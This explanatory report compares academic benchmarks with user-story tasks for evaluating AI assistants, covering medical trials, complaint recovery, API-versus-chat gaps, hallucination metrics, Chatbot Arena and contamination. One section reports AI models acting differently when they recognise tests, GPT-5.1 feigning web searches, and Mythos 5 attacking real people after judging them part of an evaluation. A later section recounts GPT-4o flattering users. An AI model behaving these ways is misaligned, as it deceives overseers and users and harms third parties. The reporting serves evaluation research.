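The scores probably also understate how well assistants do in ordinary use. In a follow-up message, a user may ask for something they thought of only while reading the response, which no assistant could have anticipated. Li and colleagues also kept only conversations with a clear and actionable follow-up, so the data leave out people who got what they wanted and left.

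### Missing facts and unasked questions

A good assistant might ask the tenant for the dates missing from her message. Academic benchmark questions include the facts needed to answer them, so asking for more counts as a wrong answer.

Models seem to be weaker at collecting information than at using it. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 language models with eight human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The experts scored 4.25 for interview quality and the best models scored 3.72, but the best models scored higher than the experts on diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. These ratings are subjective, however, and the experts scored far higher on the objective measures of clinical competence.

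In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply the facts. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Participants imagined having the symptoms. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

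The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the patient.

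| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with an assistant, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models almost always named a relevant condition when working alone, but they gave people no measurable help with either task.

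The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The first was during the conversation, where the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, down from 95% when they had the full scenario. Participants often gave them too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. Even more was lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer, which included a relevant condition barely a third of the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Better questions from the assistant would reduce the first loss, and clearer advice is needed to reduce the second.

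Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models, and benchmark scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to human scores below 20%. The second test used simulated patients, who succeeded too often and varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

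The models in this trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also reading about symptoms instead of feeling them, which could make them either less careful or less anxious than real patients. Still, the trial compared people and models using the same scenarios and answers, so a lack of medical knowledge in the models can't explain most of the gap in naming conditions. Tests such as ChatBench similarly have a person use the model to answer ordinary benchmark questions.

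### Excess length and wrong tone

Under exact-match scoring, a model that gives the right number after 800 words of explanation usually gets the same mark as one that gives only the number. Multiple-choice scoring can't detect the wrong tone either, because it checks only the letter of the chosen option.

Excess length is also harder to fix than a factual mistake. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, had seven newer assistants respond to 1,000 requests that had gone badly the first time. According to a model trained to predict users' preferences, the new responses fixed 54.8% of factual errors and 53.1% of misread intentions, but only 32.8% of cases of excess length. Factual errors accounted for 6.8% of these requests.

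The right length depends partly on the reader. A retired person and a doctor asking the same question about medication may want very different amounts of detail. When two responses differed mainly in how well they suited the user's style, the trained model picked the one the user chose 62% of the time without any information about the user. With a short profile, including details such as age group, education and how heavily the person used AI, it did so 76% of the time. Human annotators did so about 81% of the time. An acceptance criterion such as "not too long" is therefore hard to apply unless the user story specifies who is asking.

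Tone was the main problem in only 2.0% of the disliked responses in UXBench. That may understate its importance, since each response could have only one main problem. When Hong and colleagues compared good and bad responses to the same request by hand, the opening sentence often made the difference. Responses that directly admitted a mistake did better than those that gave formulaic thanks for the correction.

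A warm tone does not guarantee a good response, however. In *MentalHospital*, human psychiatric experts scored 1.22 for expressed empathy, while the best models scored 2.16. A test that graded only tone would have ranked those models above the experts. Tone therefore needs to be scored separately from the quality of the advice.

### Poor recovery after a complaint

Most academic questions end with the model's answer, so the model never has to deal with a dissatisfied user. In real use, the tenant can reply that the letter is far too aggressive, and the model's next response may determine whether she continues the conversation. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt at recovery.

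Twenty-six models were tested on the UXBench cases. A reward model, trained to predict human approval, classified each new response as good or not. The table shows the results for nine of the 26 models and the share of disliked responses that each recognised when used as a judge.

| Model | New responses rated good | Replies to complaints rated good | Disliked responses recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
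| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 9.2% | 49.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.6% | 11.2% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.7% | 11.0% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5% | 12.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.3% | 12.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.2% | 9.9% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.9% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.8% | 5.4% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.0% | 3.6% | 36.9% |

No model had more than 12.8% of its replies to complaints rated good. About 46% of the replies relied mainly on an apology and another 29% on agreeing with the user, while fewer than 4% went straight to a correction. DeepSeek V3, one of the two worst performers, relied most heavily on clarifying questions. Someone who has just complained probably wants a better answer before more questions, although one model's results are weak evidence for that. Asking the models to reason step by step helped a little, but the best score stayed below 18%.

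Newer models generally wrote better responses to the 4,900 requests. Across 16 models, the correlation between release date and score was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85. The 26 models include none of the strongest ones available in December 2026. The requests are also unusually hard, because an earlier response to each had failed. With the same scoring, nine of the models averaged 45.9% on UXBench and 81.8% on WildBench, so the UXBench scores don't measure how often assistants satisfy people in general.

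### Judges that miss dissatisfaction

Evaluators who use an LLM judge for user-story tasks may miss these failures. In UXBench's prediction cases, users had liked half of the responses and disliked the other half. All 26 models identified liked responses correctly more often than disliked ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall accuracy, 75.3%, but it identified 89.1% of the liked responses and only 61.5% of the disliked ones. DeepSeek V3 classified nearly all the responses as liked.

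The task is difficult for people too. Three customer-service professionals, who each judged 50 cases, were right 66% to 74% of the time. They were no more accurate overall than the best model, but they recognised 72% to 76% of the disliked responses. A much larger share of the models' errors came from judging disliked responses to be liked. More elaborate grading didn't help. Three leading models using established multi-part rubrics recognised only 20.0% to 42.4% of the disliked responses. Asking the judge to infer what kind of person the user was before deciding raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average.

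Hong and colleagues trained their own reward model to get a better judge, using about 17,000 later responses that users had liked or disliked. It recognised 72.4% of the disliked responses in the test. The main objection to the scores for the new responses and the replies to complaints is that they came from this model. No user read the new responses. The model was also trained on feedback from users of one Chinese product, so its scores may not reflect the preferences of people elsewhere.

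The low recovery rates are especially hard to interpret. On the prediction cases, the reward model wrongly approved 27.6% of the responses that users had disliked. If it made the same errors on replies to complaints, even an assistant that never satisfied anyone would score about 28%, yet the best score was 12.8%. So the reward model must be stricter with these replies, perhaps because the conversation already contains a complaint. The scores suggest that recovery is difficult, but they don't measure the share of users a model would win back.

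The rankings are also uncertain. In 30 pairs where the reward model had approved one response and rejected the other, five experts preferred the approved one 83.3% of the time. But Hong, Lei and colleagues later tested a reward model of similar design on 800 pairs of responses where real users had chosen the one they preferred. The model's choice matched the user's only 52.75% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 82.7% for people. Such a model may be able to separate clear failures from good responses but not predict which of two decent responses a user would prefer.

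Replacing the reward model with a general LLM judge would create other problems. As a judge, GPT-5.2 ranked its own responses first among those of 18 models and approved 78.3% of them, although the reward model ranked GPT-5.2 second from last among 26. The evidence on why users disliked responses and how often judges missed that dislike is stronger than any of these rankings because it is based on what real users did.

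### From the model to the product

Evaluators usually run academic benchmarks through a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to a model. The tenant uses a chat product, where the developer may add hidden instructions, filters and tools. A fixed-answer question can show that answers are worse in the product than through the API, but only if someone also asks it in the product.

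Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the API and the chat product for seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used items from nine benchmarks, covering school-level knowledge, mathematics, common sense, social bias, factual reliability and flattery. They sent each item to both within seconds, and repeated the whole process five times. They used new accounts and a fresh chat for each question, and switched off memory and tools. They could not switch off Gemini's web search, so they added an instruction not to use it.

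The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is about the size of the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The chat products were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the products and 96.9% through the API.

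Some differences were much larger than the average. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chat product than through the API on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, while some systems did better in the product on some benchmarks. The systems' rankings also changed. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API, 92.4% to 87.3%, but lost to it in the chat product, 88.3% to 89.0%. The correlation between the API and product rankings of the seven systems averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. The rankings matched least on benchmarks where the systems had nearly equal scores, so some of the changes in order are probably due to chance.

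The researchers then tried to reproduce the products' behaviour through the API. When they added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions, the API's answers became about as inconsistent as the products'. But the accuracy gap, measured regardless of direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points across the five systems tested. Changing the amount of reasoning or the randomness of the output didn't explain the gap either.

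The main limitation is that outsiders can't confirm that a chat product and an API run the same version of a model, so some of the gap may come from a difference in versions rather than from the product around the model. This matters to a developer looking for the cause, but much less to a user, who gets the lower quality either way. The size of the gap for real users is also unknown, because Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested standard questions with most tools off, whereas users have longer conversations with search and memory on, which could help or hurt. A team that wants to know how its assistant serves people should run at least some of its user-story tasks in the finished product.

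### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. This probably matters little for a law question, because recognising an exam doesn't supply the answer, but it matters more for conduct, such as whether an assistant admits that it couldn't find a source. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of behavioural safety tests, citing work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3, both released in 2025.

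Realistic tasks give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI built tests from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user message and had a different model write the next response. To measure how recognisable these tests were, they showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the rebuilt ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of conventional tests, including the mathematics benchmark AIME and the programming benchmark SWE-Bench.

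Most of the clues were in the format, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. A user-story task written in a real user's words would lack many of these clues, but a tidy task that an evaluator wrote from scratch might still include them.

A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily reason about being tested while taking it. On tests for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a possible safety evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and no runs on AIME or SWE-Bench. Test recognition is therefore a much stronger reason to use realistic tasks when testing conduct than when testing knowledge.

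The rebuilt conversations also contained misconduct that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of rebuilt conversations would have caught this before the model's release. When they later used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing, they estimated 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test setup and the real product, so realistic requests alone were not enough for an accurate estimate.

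The method predicted large changes better than exact rates. Among comparable kinds of misconduct whose frequency changed by at least half between models, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4's rates overall, it did no better than assuming no change from the previous model. It also stops after one new response and measures only misconduct. An evaluator would have to add acceptance criteria to check whether the user reached her goal.

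Outside researchers don't have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of volunteered chats, as a substitute. The typical error in the predicted rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI suggests two likely reasons for such a difference: volunteers may have held back sensitive chats, and the way people use AI has changed since those chats were collected.

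Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

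A model's written reasoning therefore does not reliably show whether it would behave in real use as it did in a test. This reasoning may also become harder to check, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

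## Failures that academic benchmarks reveal

A user can reject a letter that is too long or too rude, but when she believes a false statement, someone who knows the right answer has to spot the error. Academic benchmarks come with the right answers, so evaluators can easily repeat a question many times, ask about subjects that few users raise, and test one ability separately from the others.

### A tax letter with the wrong threshold

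Suppose a self-employed gardener who earned 55,000 last year asks an assistant whether she has to register for sales tax. She also asks for a letter telling her clients what will happen to her prices. The assistant writes a clear, friendly letter saying that prices will stay the same because she is below the registration threshold of 60,000, but the threshold fell to 50,000 this year. (These figures are invented.) The gardener gives the response a thumbs-up, sends the letter and doesn't learn of the mistake until the tax office contacts her.

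Any evaluation based on her opinion would count this as a success. A grader would probably pass the letter too, unless he knew the threshold. An acceptance criterion could require the correct figure, but someone would have to look it up first, which adds a small academic item to the user-story task. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, describes a similar check for a test of legal work in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A document that meets every rubric criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning a serious false or invented statement.

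Once someone has found the wrong threshold, the evaluator still has to work out why the assistant used it. A few targeted items can help:

| Item | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|
| What is this year's registration threshold? | The model doesn't know the current figure |
| Here is the tax office's current page. What is the threshold? | It misreads the source |
| The threshold is 50,000 and she earned 55,000. Does she have to register? | It can't apply the rule |
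| I'm fairly sure the threshold is 60,000. Do I have to register? | It accepts a user's mistaken belief |

If the model answers 60,000 to the first item and gets the second and third right, it has probably memorized last year's figure, and a search tool may solve the problem. If it gets all four right, the error arises only when it writes the letter, perhaps because it focuses on tone and overlooks the threshold. In that case, the evaluator has to return to the full task. She should also run each item several times, since one right answer may be luck.

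### Gaps in knowledge and confident guesses

A sample of 200 logged requests might include one or two tax questions, too few to show how much an assistant knows about tax. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with 6,000 difficult questions that an AI agent wrote from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences and mathematics.

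One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The stored answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is graded partially correct, 28.0 is graded incorrect, and a response expressing uncertainty is graded "not attempted". The agent also rewrote or removed ambiguous questions. For example, it replaced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which had many possible answers, with a question about a Privy Council decision from 2020.

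The models have no tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A separate model grades the answers. If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 36 wrong and declines 4. Its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate is 90% and its index is 24. Model B answers 50 correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 45, so its accuracy is 50%, its hallucination rate is 10% and its index is 45. A ranks first on accuracy, but the gardener would be safer with B because it is more likely to tell her to check the threshold.

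In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest on the index, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. General ability did not predict reliability well. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, scored better on the index than several models that beat it on most other tests.

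Leading models now answer far more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses a revised set of 3,000 questions introduced in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and the index (67), which the company now calls the net score. These figures imply that the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it doesn't answer fully correctly, so its hallucination rate should be about 57%. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a similar rate, 59%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rate, 4%.

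A model can have a low rate without being useful. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model at 1% in an earlier version of the ranking. Such models presumably decline most of the questions.

These rates may also differ from those in ordinary use. The gardener doesn't tell her assistant that it's better to decline than to guess, so it may guess more often with her, though an assistant with web search could look up the threshold. Readers also can't directly compare hallucination rates from different tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a stated hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later that day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Without the questions and the formula, a reader can't tell how either number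 relates to a rate from AA-Omniscience.

### Easy questions asked many times

A model can also fail some of the time at a task it is able to do. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this by testing 18 models on 544 easy prompts, 316 of which include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

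The Google researchers began with AI mistakes that had been widely shared on social media. They found that prompts in broad categories such as "logical reasoning" often required several skills at once, so they divided the categories into 23 narrower abilities, 20 of which appear in the final test. Each starting prompt had to target one ability and be easy for people, and at least one of five models had to have failed it at least once in four attempts.

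*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each starting prompt in the exam has three close variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, but passed an average of only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

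If Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, it would pass about 0.978^16, or 70%, of the families. It passed many more, so its errors must be concentrated in a few. Yet each of the top five models solved every family at least once, so their remaining failures are mostly due to inconsistency, which a test with one attempt per task can't measure. Repeating the gardener's letter task 16 times would also measure inconsistency, but a grader would have to read all 16 letters.

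The results don't show how often assistants make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that models had failed. They also don't show that people are more consistent. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on single attempts, below Astra's score, and people would also find it harder to get all 16 answers right than to get one right.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These errors included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A team whose assistant handles only text should therefore look separately at the results for the 228 text prompts.

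### The GPT-4o flattery episode

The gardener gave a thumbs-up despite a factual error. Users can also approve of an assistant despite faults in how it treats people, as OpenAI discovered when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and negative emotions, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before its release, the update generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it.

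Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, were less sure. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in tone and style, but they didn't name flattery as the problem. The company had discussed the risk of flattery and was researching related issues, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but its release process had no test for flattery.

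OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results and happy users against a few people's impressions, and chose to release the update. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, so the company changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main training reward, which had kept flattery in check. One of the changes added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. If this is right, OpenAI used similar signals to train the model and to decide whether it was ready. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts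 them, even if it has become worse in other ways.

The fixed tests also missed the problem, so the episode supports testing for the specific fault rather than simply favoring academic benchmarks over user approval. For example, an evaluator could ask factual questions neutrally, ask them again with a user's mistaken belief included, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. Because the right answers are known, the user's satisfaction can't affect the score.

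OpenAI said that it would add tests for flattery to its release process and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned an optional early testing phase for volunteers. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or a poor personality, even if the only evidence was indirect or subjective and A/B tests showed that users liked the model.

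### Selective reporting in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, ranks AI models by user approval, and its rankings are among the most influential. Visitors enter a prompt, read two anonymous responses and vote for the one they prefer. The site computes ratings from these votes with a statistical model similar to Elo. If the gardener compared her friendly letter with a plainer one that had the correct threshold, she might well vote for the friendly one.

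The way companies take part can also distort the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the operators let a few companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model, then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

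Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when every version of an assistant is equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be about 20 points too high on average. If some versions really are better, picking the top one also selects for quality, but its published rating will still tend to be too high.

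Companies also gain data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all test prompts and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how much a model can gain from training on the kind of request that Arena users send, but not whether it improves at other tasks.

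The ratings also depend on which models stay in the comparison. Singh and colleagues found that the operators had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without notice, although they listed only 47 as retired. When models appear at different times and face different opponents and prompts, the statistical model's assumptions may not hold.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than rival models, and they later entered private versions of their own to measure the advantage. They asked the leaderboard's operators about the differences in November 2024. The following month, the operators published a policy that promised a consistent sampling rate for all models, but the researchers say the disparities continued.

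Singh and colleagues accept that private testing before a release has legitimate uses. They recommend that the operators publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three per company at a time. The same rules would help with academic benchmarks, since a company can also run those many times and report only the best score.

### Contamination and private items

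Public benchmark questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then repeat an answer without having the ability the question is meant to test. To reduce this risk, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version of AA-Omniscience and kept most of the new set private.

It also published a new sample and compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and scores on the public questions averaged only 0.2 points lower, so the two sets were about equally difficult when the new version came out in October 2026. If a later model does much better on the public questions, contamination is a likely explanation.

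Assistants with web access can also look up answers online during the test. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, uses an automated scanner to find attempts in which the model searched for the solution, and gives them a score of zero. The test environments for Humanity's First Exam have no internet access, and Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of its 544 prompts.

Outsiders can't check private items for mistakes or for bias towards one company's models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on organisations that hide part of their evaluation process, and it includes Chatbot Arena and Scale AI among them. The items may also not stay private, because the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers to test its model.

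Rewording questions is another defence against memorisation. If a model has memorised a question about a neon sign, changing the sign or the order of the colours will usually reveal this. But a variant can accidentally be harder than the original, so evaluators should try the variants on people or on several models before blaming memorisation for a lower score.

### Saturation and refreshed items

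Tests can also become too easy as models improve. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy was 39% in November 2025. It had reached 57% by the time Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the leader on accuracy, and 67% by the time GPT-6 Astra was in the ranking. The company then removed the questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell, but the leading model already answers 79% of the new set correctly.

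CritPt v2 tests research-level physics with 70 problems. Seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis also reports a score for the other 40.

Small differences between scores near the top of the scale are weak evidence that one model is better. If two models answer 96% and 97% of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself. Comparing the models question by question can be more precise, but only the few questions that just one of them answers correctly help show which is better.

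Refreshing a test restores those differences but makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions of AA-Omniscience are not directly comparable. Removing the questions that today's leading models can answer also leaves a set tailored to their weaknesses, so a new model with different weaknesses may look better than it would on a fresh random sample.

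### Faulty items and cues in the answer format

A benchmark's known answers are useful only if they're correct, and several major benchmarks have recently needed repairs. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned and updated set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge that originally had 2,500. Terminal-Bench 4.1 contains the same 66 computer tasks as version 4.0 but uses updated programs to check the results. Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous and mistaken questions in AA-Omniscience.

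Such faults matter most when models are strong. If 20 of 1,000 stored answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98%, and a model that has memorised the answer key will score higher. Evaluators should recheck the questions on which the best models are marked wrong, especially when several models agree on the same answer. Some answers also go out of date. The gardener's threshold was correct last year, so a question about it needs a date and someone responsible for updating the answer.

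The format can also give away part of an answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest at random from m options. Its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70% on four-option questions means it knows about 60% of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used MMLU knowledge test with ten options per question, the same score means it knows about 67%. But models rarely guess at random. They can rule out absurd options or notice that the correct one is more detailed, and then these estimates are too high. Asking for a short written answer, as AA-Omniscience does, removes these cues, but someone then has to decide whether answers such as 24.8 and 25 are equivalent.

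### The same faults in published user-story tasks

Contamination affects user-story tasks as soon as someone publishes them. The experiment with Chatbot Arena data shows that training on similar requests can raise a score even without the exact test items. Private tasks and new requests help here too. Rewording is harder because a small change to a real request can alter what the user wants.

Saturation depends on how evaluators score the tasks. If a response must meet every acceptance criterion to pass, leading models can eventually pass nearly every task. Pairwise comparison has no maximum score, but graders may see no important difference between two very good letters.

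Both kinds of test contain faulty items. When Artificial Analysis prepared its own version of GDPval, it found that some of the Office files had damaged or missing parts and would not open in LibreOffice, a free office program. A model that failed such a task might have been able to do the work. Mistakes in acceptance criteria are harder to find, because graders often disagree about free-form responses anyway and may not suspect the criterion.

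User-story tasks have no answer options that could hint at the right answer, but a published rubric can have a similar effect. A model trained on the rubric for the tenant's letter could learn to mention both phone calls and leave a marked space for the date without getting better at writing letters in general. LLM judges also make errors, so even a private task with sound criteria can produce the wrong score.

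## Whether the two kinds of test measure the same thing

User-story tasks usually cost far more to write and grade than academic benchmarks. If both kinds of test rank models in the same order, an evaluator may wonder why she should pay for both.

The evidence mostly supports a strong correlation between models' scores on academic benchmarks and on user-story tasks, at least when the models differ widely in ability. The argument for dropping user-story tasks and keeping only the cheaper academic benchmarks also depends on a much weaker claim, that strongly correlated tests provide the same information.

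These correlations are calculated across models, each of which has one score from each test. The correlation is close to 1 if the models that score higher on one test also score higher on the other. A rank correlation uses only the models' order on each test.

### Human ratings of four Llama models

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared academic scores with people's judgements. They ran four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. They paid 2,104 people to compare the models' responses with those of GPT-3.5 in 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers then sorted the ratings by subject, which gave each model 55 human-evaluation scores.

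Average human ratings correlated strongly with average benchmark scores in every broad subject area, but not in some narrower categories. Ratings for safety, and for prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful responses, correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break the rules more easily, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. Ratings for open question answering and "language assistance" had correlations near zero. One language-assistance prompt is a request for a friendlier version of "I need you to stop parking in my space", much like what the tenant wants for her landlord.

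Four models are too few to establish either the strong correlations or the exceptions. There are only 24 ways to order four models, so two unrelated tests have a 1 in 24 chance of producing the same order. If all 160 benchmarks were unrelated to a given human score, about seven would still put the models in the same order by chance. So it is unsurprising that the researchers found some correlated benchmarks for every human score.

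The four models also differ mainly in size, so any two scores that improve with size will correlate. The researchers predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models, and the predictions were close. But a 13-billion-parameter model will usually score between the 7-billion and 34-billion versions anyway. The researchers warn against reading too much into predictions from such a small sample.

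### One general ability or several

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a much larger set of models, taken from Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and twelve benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. Zhu calls the other four economic because they resemble paid work. They are GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (a test of computer tasks), and two tests from the tau-bench family, in which an agent serves a simulated customer.

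The main results cover only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Among these, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79, and every pair correlates positively. The economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as they do with each other.

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human mental tests, looks for a small number of hidden abilities that could produce such a pattern. With one hidden ability, a model's score on benchmark j is

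z_j = λ_j × f + e_j.

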